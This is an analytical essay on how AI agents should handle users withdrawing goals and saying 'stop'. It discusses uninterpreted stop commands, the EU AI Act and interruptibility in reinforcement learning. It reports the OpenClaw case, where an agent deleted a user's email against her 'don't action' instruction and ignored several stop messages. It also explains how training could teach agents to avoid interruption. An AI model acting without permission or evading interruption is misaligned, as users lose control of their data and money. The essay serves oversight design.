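Ferguson and Allen let the Task Manager reject what the user proposes. This is reasonable for new goals. If the user asks for a projector at 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m., the assistant should check whether they want two or have forgotten the first request. But the Task Manager should not be able to reject the user's withdrawal of a goal. A joint commitment needs both parties, so it ends when the user withdraws. If the user cancels a ticket purchase, the agent can mention that the fare is about to rise, but only after it has stopped the purchase.

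Ferguson and Allen do not spell out what the assistant owes the user after that. Three duties seem to follow from their account:

1. **Drop the goal.** The agent should also drop every smaller goal that served only this one, such as finding a taxi to the airport.
2. **Report what it has already done.** The user may have withdrawn in the belief that the agent had not booked anything yet.
3. **Offer to undo it.** Undoing a booking is a new task with its own costs, so it needs the user's agreement.

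Under the third duty, an agent whose user cancels a trip should ask before cancelling the hotel, even though the user often won't want the room. The user may want to give it to a friend or may be about to choose another date, and a cancelled room may not be available again. Asking does little harm unless a deadline is near. If free cancellation ends in ten minutes, the agent should mention that first. Users could also agree in advance that the agent may cancel anything that is free to cancel.

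### A half-completed booking

Suppose the agent has reserved a hotel and emailed a colleague the user's arrival time. It has just sent the payment for the flight when the user says "forget the trip". Each part of the trip is in a different state:

| | State | What the agent does at once | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Not booked | Drops it | Nothing |
| Hotel | Reserved, with free cancellation until six o'clock | Leaves it alone | That the room is still reserved, with an offer to cancel it before six |
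| Email | Sent | Nothing | That the colleague expects the user, with an offer to send a correction |
| Flight | Payment sent, no reply from the airline | Tries to abort the payment, then checks whether it went through | That the outcome is uncertain, and then the result and the refund terms |

The flight is the hardest case, because the agent doesn't know whether it has bought a ticket. If it answered only "Okay, I've stopped", the user would reasonably assume there was no ticket. Checking with the airline means acting after the user has withdrawn the goal, but the check changes nothing, and the agent can't give an honest report without it. If the payment went through, the agent should ask before requesting a refund, since the airline may charge for one.

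If the user had said "no, the 15th" at the same moment, the agent would still need to find out about the payment, but it would have more to sort out. The taxi can wait for the new date, but the hotel may need different nights and the colleague needs the new arrival time. If the agent has already bought the ticket for the 14th, it has to replace it. Buying the new ticket first could leave the user with two if the airline refuses a refund. If the agent cancels the old one first, the 15th could sell out and the user would have no ticket. Changing the existing ticket avoids both risks but may involve a fee. The user chose the 15th without knowing any of this, so the agent should explain the cost and ask before making the change.

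A general undo button won't handle these cases. VS Code has checkpoints that restore the user's files and the chat history to an earlier state, but Microsoft notes that they do not reverse changes to external services. If a travel-booking agent worked this way, a user who went back to a point before the hotel booking would still have the room, but the booking would no longer appear in the conversation. The agent would therefore not offer to cancel the room, and might even reserve a second one. To prevent this, it needs a separate list of its external actions that remains when the user rewinds the conversation.

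## A stop command that works without being interpreted

An agent can drop a goal and report what it has done only if it realises that the user has withdrawn the goal. It may not. A user who says "forget the trip" while the agent is buying a plane ticket could find that the agent merely stops describing the trip and completes the purchase. The user then needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on being understood. The argument for providing one runs as follows:

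1. An override must work when the system has misjudged the user.
2. A stop that passes through the system's own interpretation can fail in just those cases.
3. So at least one way to stop must bypass interpretation.

Interpretation here means any judgement by the agent about what the user meant, whether the user is right, or whether stopping suits the task. A program that checks a message against a fixed list of words makes no such judgement, so it gives the same result no matter how badly the agent has misunderstood the task.

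The argument is only that an agent needs some way to be stopped that doesn't depend on its interpretation. The agent should also stop for messages it has to interpret, such as "I'm having second thoughts about this", which nobody would put on a list of commands.

A stop command should work even when the agent disagrees and the user may be wrong. For example, someone might misread the date and stop a payment that is due tonight. If the agent stopped only when it agreed, the user could only make suggestions. A mistaken stop is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken refusal to stop, since the user can restart the payment. The case for obeying a mistaken stop is weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a robot carrying something heavy.

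A stop command that an agent has to interpret can fail in just the cases that matter, because the misunderstanding that leads the agent to do the wrong thing can also affect how it interprets the objection. An agent acting as if it has permission to clear out an inbox may apply "do not do that" to only one email. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in models that treated a correction as unreliable and kept to the first version of the problem.

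Ordinary testing could hide this weakness. Suppose that an agent misjudges the user in 1 run out of 100, and that it misses 20% of stop requests in those runs but only 1% in the others. If testers send one stop request in every run, the share it misses is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0119

The agent would pass with a score of 98.8%, but it would miss one in five requests when it had misjudged the user, which is when people are most likely to say "stop".

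A designer could have a second model read the user's messages and decide whether to halt the first. This would help because the second model might not share the first one's misunderstanding of the task. But it could still misread the user, who would then have no other way to stop the first model.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent called OpenClaw kept deleting her email while she told it to stop. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

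Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, reproduced in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* (Willison, 2026), the same request had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long for the model, and in this case it lost her instruction to wait. The agent started running commands to put old email in the trash, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

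Yue sent four messages in about three minutes:

| Time | Message | Could it trigger OpenClaw's stop command then? | Could it after the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

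OpenClaw already had a stop command that bypassed the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that replaced the old rule, shows that the program had accepted the formal command "/stop" and six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each word had to be the whole message. Capitals made no difference, but an exclamation mark seems to have prevented a match. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* points out that Yue tried variations on "stop" but never the word by itself, which should have ended the run.

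The developers then added more phrases, including Yue's last two messages word for word. The code change included a test to confirm that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release notes for version 2026.2.24 list it as a stop phrase (OpenClaw, 2026).

The case supports part of the argument, since the agent had misjudged what Yue wanted and nothing she typed in ordinary language stopped it. It is less clear that the model misread her messages, because it may not have received "Do not do that" until it was too late. OpenClaw can insert a new message into a run or queue it, depending on a setting, and the screenshots do not establish which setting she had. The result for Yue was the same either way, but a developer would fix a misread message differently from a delayed one.

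The case is at least as good evidence for one objection to a fixed command, that people don't know it or forget it. OpenClaw had a stop command that didn't need to be interpreted, but a specialist in AI alignment failed to trigger it three times in a row.

Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it never happened. The accounts also differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds, and Tom's Hardware says it wiped the entire inbox. The cause is uncertain too. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. A single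 incident also can't show how often agents keep acting after being told to stop.

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote a rule in its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file in effect survives compaction, so the rule is safer there than in the conversation. But the rule works only if the model reads it and applies it correctly, while the longer list of stop phrases works even if the model doesn't.

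### Objections to a fixed stop

A spoken stop word still has to be recognised. The robot Luna obeyed every keyword that its recogniser caught, but the recogniser missed 4 of 47. Whether a recogniser catches "stop" depends on noise, the microphone and the speaker's voice, not on what the agent believes about the task, so the stop is no more likely to fail when the agent has misjudged the user. The user can also tell when the agent hasn't stopped, and try again.

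Repeating the command is little help to someone whose speech the recogniser regularly misses, as may happen to people who stutter. The objection therefore holds for a voice agent whose only stop command is a spoken word, but not for uninterpreted stops in general, because a key or button doesn't need a recogniser.

An abrupt halt can leave an action half done. If an agent is moving files to a new disk and stops after deleting the originals but before checking the copies, the user may be worse off than if it had finished. An agent booking travel causes a similar problem if it stops between paying for a ticket and entering the passenger's name.

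The designer can deal with this in advance by deciding, for each kind of action, whether a stop should abort it, let it finish or reverse it. The program then applies that decision without relying on the model to judge the timing. For example, if entering the passenger's name takes two seconds and has to follow the payment, the designer can treat the two steps as a single action, so that a stop takes effect before both or after both. The designer must not treat the whole trip as a single action, because the agent would then finish everything before it stopped.

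Some actions are better stopped partway than finished. A loop that deletes email runs as a single command, but the user would much rather keep half the inbox than lose all of it. In such cases, the program should kill the command as soon as the user interrupts.

A stop command that bypasses interpretation arrives quickly, but some systems can't halt an action that has already begun. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, the documentation for a program that controls small motors, describes a stop signal that skips the queue of ordinary commands so that it doesn't wait behind the movement it is meant to interrupt. The signal halts only continuous motion and certain maintenance cycles. If the motor has been told to move to a particular position, it completes the move. A stop command has much the same limit when a payment request has already gone to the bank.

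**Users forget the command, or find it rude.** Yue's messages show how people phrase a stop when alarmed, and some people who talked to Luna felt uncomfortable saying "stop" to it. Accepting more phrases helps with both problems. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the program now accepts 20 English phrases, including the more polite "please stop", as well as common equivalents in other languages.

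No list of stop phrases will be complete. OpenClaw's 20 phrases do not include "stop it" or "stop deleting my email." "Wait" was one of the original six words but is no longer on the list, and OpenClaw gives no reason. Anyone who learned to type "wait" would now send the agent a steering message.

A visible button is a better answer, because the user doesn't have to remember anything or word a request. A message that the model has to interpret can still serve as a backup if the program holds back deletions and purchases until the model has read it, as it could for a steering message. "Do not do that" would then have caused at least a pause, though the model could still have misread the message and resumed.

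**False triggers interrupt work the user wants done.** If the word "stop" halted a travel-booking agent wherever it occurred, the agent would halt when the user asked for a flight with one stop. OpenClaw avoids this by requiring the stop phrase to be the entire message, but this rule misses some real requests to stop, as Yue found.

A designer can accept more false triggers if each one does little harm. After a stop, the program can keep the chosen flight and passenger details so that the user can continue with one tap. The last seat could still sell while the agent is idle, but the user can at least see that the agent has stopped, whereas a missed stop may go unnoticed until the payment has gone through.

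False triggers can also come from other people. OpenClaw acts immediately only on commands from senders the owner has approved, so a stranger in a group chat can't halt the agent. That rule is sensible for most commands, but a household might prefer a looser one for "stop" alone, so that a husband can halt his wife's agent when it is buying the wrong ticket.

### Keyword, button and enforced halt

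A user can ask an agent to stop with a keyword or a button, but some software has to carry out the stop. In most agents this should be the program that runs the model, because the model can act only through it. If that program stops executing tool calls, the agent has stopped, whatever the model writes next.

OpenClaw's *Slash commands* calls this program the Gateway, and explains that it handles standalone commands itself. When such a command comes from an approved sender, *Slash commands* adds, it skips both the message queue and the model. A stop then has these effects:

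1. The Gateway aborts the current run.
2. It clears any messages waiting for the agent in that conversation.
3. It stops any helper agents that the run had started.
4. It replies to the user with the number of helpers stopped.

Without the second step, a waiting message could restart the agent. Without the third, an agent that delegates work could stop while its helpers kept working.

| | Spoken keyword | Button | Halt enforced by the software that runs the agent |
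|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | The right word and a voice the recogniser can follow | A free hand and the right screen or device | A keyword, a button or another way to reach the software |
| How it can fail | The recogniser misses the word, or isn't listening while the agent works in silence | The user can't find it, or the connection drops | Work that the software doesn't track continues |
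| Likely false triggers | A television, another person, an innocent use of the word | An accidental tap | Whatever falsely triggers the keyword or button |
| Where it suits | Phone calls, driving, cooking | Agents on a screen | Any agent that acts |

Stop buttons that look the same can work differently. The one on OpenClaw's own web page aborts the run directly. Another product's button might send the model a message that the user would like it to stop, which the model then has to interpret. Both buttons would appear to work as long as the model followed such requests, so a tester would have to press the button when the model would otherwise continue despite being asked to stop.

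A stop button also has to be within the user's reach, so one on the host machine is not enough for an agent that people supervise from another room or city. Yue was writing from her phone, in an ordinary messaging app that had no Stop button for the agent. She could have typed "stop", but otherwise she had to get to the computer.

OpenClaw's enforced halt does not cover processes that the agent has started in the background, such as a long script. According to OpenClaw's instructions, the user has to ask the agent to kill them. Stopping a runaway script therefore still depends on the model interpreting the request correctly. The software could avoid this by keeping its own record of every process the agent starts and ending all of them when the user sends "stop".

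Users may also confuse one kind of stop with another. According to AllThings.How, a website of technical guides, OpenClaw's "/stop" ends the agent's current session, while a command typed on the host computer shuts down the Gateway. The site says users commonly mix up the two when a run seems to hang. Shutting down the Gateway is more drastic, and it leaves the user unable to ask the agent what it had done. Ideally, "/stop" would be thorough enough that people seldom needed to shut down the Gateway.

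These mechanisms help only if someone is watching. Yue caught the deletions while they were happening. If she had been asleep, only a limit enforced beforehand could have protected the inbox, such as a program that refuses to delete more than ten emails without approval.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that humans be able to stop high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as credit and employment or as safety parts of certain products. Under *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system or interrupt" it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A separate clause covers their power to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

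The phrase about a safe state addresses the worry about half-done actions. The law leaves the provider to work out what a safe halt would be for a particular system, and doesn't require everything to stop at the same instant.

The article doesn't explicitly require a stop to work without the system interpreting it. The comparison with a button suggests that it should, since a button doesn't depend on interpretation, but a provider might still argue that typing "please stop" to a model is "a similar procedure".

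It also gives the overseer, who may not be the user, the power to stop the agent. If a bank used a high-risk agent to interview loan applicants, the bank's employee would have the stop button. An applicant who wanted to end the interview would have to rely on whatever else the bank provided. Most of the agents discussed so far, including a travel agent and an assistant that tidies an inbox, would probably not count as high-risk.

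Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, amended the act to postpone them. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

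Another clause of the article requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Yue described something similar when she wrote that she had grown overconfident because the agent had worked on the toy inbox for weeks.

### Whether interruptions teach an agent to avoid them

A stop can work perfectly and still have an unwanted effect on an agent that learns from experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions are meant to protect the robot, but they change its task by making trips outside less rewarding than its designers intended, so it may learn to stay inside.

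Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, b) for any action b)

Sarsa target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number that sets how much later rewards count. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot takes it.

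Suppose that sorting boxes is worth 7. Walking out to the yard earns nothing in itself, but once there the robot can fetch a box, which is worth 10, or go back in, which is worth 2. On half of its trips, a person makes it go back in. With γ set to 1, the two methods value the yard like this:

| | Value of going to the yard | Value of staying inside | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
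| Q-learning | 10 | 7 | Go to the yard |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 7 | Stay inside |
| Modified Sarsa | 10 | 7 | Go to the yard |

Q-learning ignores the forced returns because fetching a box is still the best action in the yard, whereas standard Sarsa averages them in. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa slightly, so that its target uses an action drawn from the policy the robot would be following if nobody had interrupted it, instead of the action the interruption forced. The table assumes that the robot would by then always choose to fetch.

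Q-learning avoids the problem only if the interruption counts as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so the training data must record going back inside as the robot's action. If the data instead recorded that the robot chose to fetch a box and ended up indoors, the estimated value of fetching would fall to 6, and a robot using Q-learning would also learn to avoid the yard. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn the value of fetching. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs allow interruptions to become almost certain over time, but only gradually enough for the robot to keep exploring.

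A travel-booking agent could learn a similar lesson. Users can object to a purchase more easily if the agent announces the price first, so they would interrupt those runs more often. If the developers reward completed bookings and score interrupted runs as failures, training could favour buying without announcing the price. The agent could learn this just by repeating what had scored well, without having any view about being stopped.

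Language-model agents mostly learn by methods other than Q-learning and Sarsa, so the proofs do not directly apply to them. The result also concerns only the incentives that training creates. It doesn't show that a model will obey a stop command, because in Orseau and Armstrong's setting the interruption replaces the robot's chosen action with another, so the robot cannot refuse. An email agent trained to have no incentive to avoid interruptions could still misread "do not do that" and keep deleting emails unless the software running it stopped the deletions.

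## Where human conversation is a poor guide

Much of the research on who leads a conversation comes from recordings of people talking to each other: experts with clients, instructors with apprentices, pairs planning rail shipments. This research can mislead designers of conversational machines, because users often treat a machine differently from a person, and the machine's role in the conversation often differs from a person's.

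### The same people with and without the lead

Smith and Gordon (1997), in *Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior*, considered human conversations a good basis for a first model of a task, but thought it difficult to tell which findings would apply to conversations with machines. They quote Fraser and Gilbert, who would have been surprised if conversations with computers "followed precisely the same rules". Researchers can instead have a hidden person play the computer, because users then adapt their speech to what they believe is a machine. But a person can't easily imitate a program's misunderstandings or consistently apply its rules for taking the lead. Recordings of a real system avoid this problem, though they may reflect that system's quirks.

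Smith and Gordon therefore used a real system and varied how much it directed the conversation. Their Circuit Fix-It Shop talked users through repairing a small electronic circuit, usually by finding a missing wire. In directive mode, the computer kept to its own next step and ignored the user's attempts to move to another. In declarative mode, the user could move to any step and the computer contributed relevant facts. Suppose the user reported that the light was off when the computer's next step was to get the switch up. In directive mode, the computer would tell the user to put the switch up. In declarative mode, it would mention that the light is on when the switch is up.

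Eight students attempted 141 repairs, with these results:

| | Computer leads (directive) | User leads (declarative) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs completed | 88% | 80% |
| Average time for a completed repair | 8.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| User utterances per completed repair | 27.6 | 10.7 |
| Utterances under the computer's control | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| Stages of the conversation that the user opened | 9% | 37% |
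| Known misunderstandings that users tried to correct | 24% | 52% |

The system knew only 125 words, took about eight seconds to reply, and required users to begin each utterance with "verbie" and end it with "over". Nobody could talk over it, so an interruption here meant moving to a different step of the repair. Smith and Gordon advise caution in generalising from so few students. But the same students behaved quite differently depending on how far the machine let them lead. The high share of control that Walker and Whittaker found among human instructors is therefore not a fixed feature of expert-novice conversation that designers can copy.

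### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, a listener who sees a problem must interrupt. Walker and Whittaker conclude that if nobody interrupts, the two parties' beliefs agree. The argument needs three premises:

1. If something were wrong, the listener would notice.
2. A listener who noticed could object in time.
3. A listener who could object would bother to.

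*Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (Walker, 1996) reached the more cautious conclusion that a speaker may assume acceptance by default, but that later evidence can cancel the assumption. The assumption holds only if the listener has a recognised opportunity to react just after the speaker asserts or proposes something, and both people follow the principle of pointing out any discrepancy they detect as soon as possible. Even when both conditions are met, the listener can't object to a discrepancy they haven't detected.

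People who work with agents often don't notice the agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they moved on only when they were satisfied. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed, they still rated their certainty 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, so even advanced programmers often had no objection to faulty code.

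A quiet user may also be about to find a problem. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants were reading or thinking during this time. An agent that took their silence as permission to continue could move on while the user was still carefully checking its work.

An agent can make problems easier to notice, but the effect on users' vigilance may not last. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed visibly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and the second figure comes from six people. When a travel agent reads out "the 14th", the user has a good chance of noticing a wrong date because they know the right one, but they have no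 such chance with a baggage rule that the agent never mentions.

These results come from a laboratory, where participants who know that researchers are tracking their gaze probably pay more attention than usual. In Dissanayake and colleagues' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real settings.

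Noticing a problem is also useless if the user has no time to object. On the telephone, a human travel agent proposes a flight and waits for the client's reply. A software agent can choose a flight and pay for it within seconds, or work in the background for hours without proposing anything, perhaps while the user is asleep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, so they need to supervise it while it runs. To do that, they need opportunities to react, which a fast agent has to create deliberately.

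An agent could announce, "I'll buy this ticket in ten minutes unless you object", but the user can object only if they see the message. Silence from someone who hasn't opened it doesn't show whether they agree. For a costly purchase, the agent should wait for the user to say yes.

Even users who know about a problem and have time to object may let it pass. When the Circuit Fix-It Shop seriously misheard a student, the experimenter could tell the student what it had heard, but not what to do about it. Students then tried to correct only 24% of these misunderstandings in directive mode, where the machine led, and 52% in declarative mode. Smith and Gordon had expected people to give up when the machine led, because it would continue its own line of reasoning whatever they said. If they are right, silence is least reliable as a sign of agreement when the agent has the most control.

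People also differ in how readily they object. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) found that men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did when the assistants made errors. An agent that treated silence as consent would therefore tend to take more unwanted actions for women than for men.

A short calculation shows how much the three premises matter. Let p be the probability that the plan is wrong, and d the probability that the user would object if it were. For simplicity, assume that users never object to a correct plan. After the user has stayed silent, the probability that the plan is wrong is

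P(wrong | silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Users object only if they notice the problem, have time to speak and bother to do it, so d is the product of three probabilities. For an attentive client on the telephone, each might be 0.9, which makes d about 0.73. If p is 0.2, silence then lowers the probability of a mistake from 20% to about 6%. For the user of a fast agent, the probabilities might be 0.4 for noticing and 0.5 for bothering, which are close to the figures from the two experiments, and 0.5 for having time, which is a guess. That makes d 0.1, and silence lowers the probability of a mistake from 20% only to about 18%.

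### Why knowing more doesn't entitle the agent to lead

Two people in conversation have similar rights to speak, and the better-informed one seems to win more often, as the "system" did in 16 of 23 conflicts over rail shipments. That is reasonable when partners share a goal. But a user has the right to override even a better-informed agent, because the trip and the money belong to the user and the agent is working on the user's behalf. Similarly, a passenger can tell a taxi driver to pull over even if the driver knows the city better.

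Smith and Gordon describe a model by Guinn (1996) that evaluates each party's competence at each goal and gives the lead to whoever is more competent. This could work well for dividing up a task, since an agent usually knows more about fares and a user more about their own diary. But it would be a perverse rule for overrides, because users would lose power over an agent as it became more capable.

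Competence is also hard to compare when the two parties know different things, as the pump instructors and their apprentices did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that human oversight lets people add their own context and preferences and respond to changing requirements, as well as fix errors. Only the user may know that the conference has moved to the 15th. A user with no new information may no longer want to go, and that is reason enough to stop the booking.

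In Smith and Gordon's study, students completed slightly more repairs when the computer led (directive mode), but this doesn't show that the students led badly, because much of the trouble came from speech recognition. Students spoke in longer utterances when they led, and the computer misunderstood 25% of these, compared with 15% in directive mode. Misrecognition caused 13 of the 23 failures.

Tutoring is a better counterexample. A student who interrupts a software tutor with "just tell me the answer" is trying to change the task, and a good tutor may refuse because giving the answer would defeat the purpose of the lesson, whether the student chose it or a school set it. But the tutor is only declining to give one kind of help. It can still fall silent when the student interrupts, or end the lesson when the student says "stop". An adult who chose the lesson can also change its purpose. For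 a child doing schoolwork, the school has a say in that purpose too, but it doesn't need the tutor to keep talking when the child interrupts.

Emergency guidance is harder. Suppose an agent is telling a caller how to give chest compressions, and the caller interrupts to ask whether to fetch some water. The agent should tell the caller to keep pressing, because it is better informed than the caller and delay could kill someone. It still needs to listen to every interruption, because the next one might be "he's breathing", which only the caller can know. Researchers have begun to study such cases. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) extends safety research on clinical conversational AI to interruptions, using language models for simulation and judging.

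If the caller says "stop" and the agent obeys, the harm falls mainly on the patient. A user's right to stop an agent is strongest when the goal is the user's alone, so it is weaker when a stranger's survival is at stake. Before going quiet, the agent could reasonably give one short warning that stopping could be fatal and put a human dispatcher on the line. This exception depends on the danger to a third person, so it doesn't justify a travel agent that keeps booking because it knows more about fares than the user.

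### Typed messages and silent work

People who talk over each other can settle who continues within half a second, partly by raising their voices, but typed chat has no equivalent. Suppose an agent is about to buy a ticket for the 14th and the user wants the 15th. A voice agent can pause as soon as the user starts to speak, but a text agent normally receives nothing until the user presses Enter, perhaps several seconds after starting to type, and it could buy the wrong ticket in that time.

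Software can make up for some of this. Many chat programs can detect when someone is typing, so the program that runs the agent could hold back purchases until the message arrives or the user stops typing. A keystroke would then work like the first sound of a spoken interruption. Text also avoids speech recognition errors, such as mishearing "15th".

Typing also removes tone of voice, which people rely on to distinguish acceptance from doubt. Walker studied radio calls about money in which one person repeated, paraphrased or drew a conclusion from what the other had just said. Of 67 such replies, 24 ended on a high tone and questioned the previous remark. The other 43 ended on a middle or low tone and accepted it. If a user types "the 14th" after an agent proposes that date, the agent can't tell whether the user is accepting the date or questioning it. A question mark would signal doubt,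 but people in a hurry may leave it out.

People can object to a statement without contradicting it. In Walker's example, one person says "There's a man in the garage" and the other replies "There's something in the garage". The reply is consistent with there being a man, but it suggests that the second speaker doesn't accept this. If an AI travel agent proposes a direct flight and an airport hotel, and the user types "the direct flight is good", it would book both if it looked only for contradictions. The user may have meant to turn down the hotel, so the agent should ask.

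The larger difference is that an agent can act while neither party is speaking. The rules assign control after each utterance and don't cover what happens in between. If the user's last message was "book the trip", that command gives the user control until somebody speaks again. The agent could then spend ten minutes choosing and paying for flights while the user, according to the rules, remained in control.

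Smith and Gordon's recordings show the reverse case, in which a person works silently and the computer can lose track of the repair. In one directive repair, the computer and the student exchanged 35 utterances. In one declarative repair they needed only seven, because the student set the switch and knob, added the missing wire and tested the circuit without discussing each step. The researchers labelled each utterance with the stage of the repair that its speaker had in mind and the stage that the repair had actually reached. These differed in 6.7% of utterances in declarative mode and 1.7% in directive mode.

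When a software agent works silently, the user's knowledge of what it is doing goes out of date. A user who believes the agent is still comparing fares may take their time to object, unaware that it is already too late. The agent can reduce this risk by showing what it is doing. A notice that it is about to pay would be more useful than a list of forty completed steps, which is easy to ignore.

### The manners and habits people bring to machines

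People talk to machines differently from how they talk to each other. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) compares second-language learners' conversations with human and AI partners. Conversations between people averaged 66.5 turns and those with the AI averaged 22.2, although the AI conversations lasted only about a fifth less time. The speaker therefore changed about every 11 seconds between people and every 27 seconds with the AI. Learners also spoke for longer at a time to the AI (10.8 seconds, compared with 7.7). Language practice is an unusual setting, but fewer changes of turn mean fewer natural openings for a correction.

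*Talking Turns* (2025) also found conversations with GPT-4o's voice mode less interactive. In about two and a half hours of recordings from six speakers, the model paused 11.4 times a minute, while gaps between speakers occurred only 2.3 times a minute. A user who waits for a silence before objecting would often have to guess whether the model had finished.

People also want different things from a machine. In *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 university staff and students. Interviewees valued mutual understanding, trust, humour and attentive listening in conversations with other people, partly because these build relationships. For agents, they described almost the same qualities in purely practical terms, and questioned whether they needed a bond with an agent at all. They compared talking to agents with talking to strangers or casual acquaintances.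 Most had rarely or never used voice assistants, so regular users today might answer differently.

If users want a tool, much of the politeness that surrounds human interruptions has no purpose, because cutting off an agent doesn't damage a relationship the way cutting off a friend may. The habit of politeness can still persist, as it did for the participants who felt rude saying "stop" to the robot Luna.

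An agent that copies human manners can also make a worse impression. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people videos of a voice agent interrupting someone who was playing Tetris. One version of the agent imitated how people had interrupted players in earlier experiments. It waited for a quiet moment, spoke faster when the situation was urgent, rephrased its questions and sometimes began with "hey" or "excuse me". The other version read each question as written after a fixed delay, adjusted only as much as needed to avoid the quiet moments.

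Viewers rated the imitation lower for competence and dependability (37.3, compared with 42.8), and found it no more human-like and no better timed. They also seemed to find its manner less appropriate, but the paper describes that question once as asking whether the manner was "appropriate" and once whether it was "disruptive". The dependability result is more reliable because it comes from a separate questionnaire. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the changes in behaviour made the agent seem inconsistent. Viewers might have got used to them with time, and people who are interrupted themselves may judge differently from people watching a video. Still, for an agent that has to interrupt to ask about a payment, the results support interrupting the same way every time.

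Habits from human conversation can also fail outright. *Everything Counts* describes Emma, a visually impaired woman who was using ChatGPT's voice mode to hear a newspaper article. She had never talked to a voice agent before. Whenever the agent finished a sentence, she responded as she would to a person, with words such as "oui" and "d'accord". Five times, the agent then cut itself off as it was starting the next sentence. After the fifth, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as if she had made a slip. She gave no more such responses in the remaining several minutes.

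Emma had learned to keep quiet so that the agent would keep reading. Her silence no longer showed whether she was following, so an agent that took it as agreement would be relying on a habit it had caused. But the agent's tendency to stop when she spoke helped her when she wanted to override it. When she told it to read out the full article instead of a summary, it stopped and agreed. This example involves one person using a 2025 product, and newer systems may handle "oui" better.

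Wake words, the names people say to get a voice assistant's attention, have also created a habit of addressing assistants by name. *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021) asked people to write conversations with an assistant that had no technical limits. Users addressed the assistant by name in 73.1% of the conversations they started, though a perfect assistant would presumably know when someone was talking to it. Some people may just find it natural to use a name, but a designer should expect others to think they must say it before the agent will listen.

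That belief would delay an objection, and a system that did require a name could miss the objection. The experimenter taught users of the Circuit Fix-It Shop to say "verbie" and "over", but still had to remind them to do so, or to wait for a reply, about once every 33 utterances. Someone who sees an agent buying the wrong ticket is even more likely to forget, so the agent should accept "stop" with or without its name.

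### What does carry over

Despite these differences, people clarify, correct and change the subject when they talk to machines. In Smith and Gordon's recordings, 79% of the 248 control shifts happened because the user was trying to correct a misunderstanding or had raised a new part of the task.

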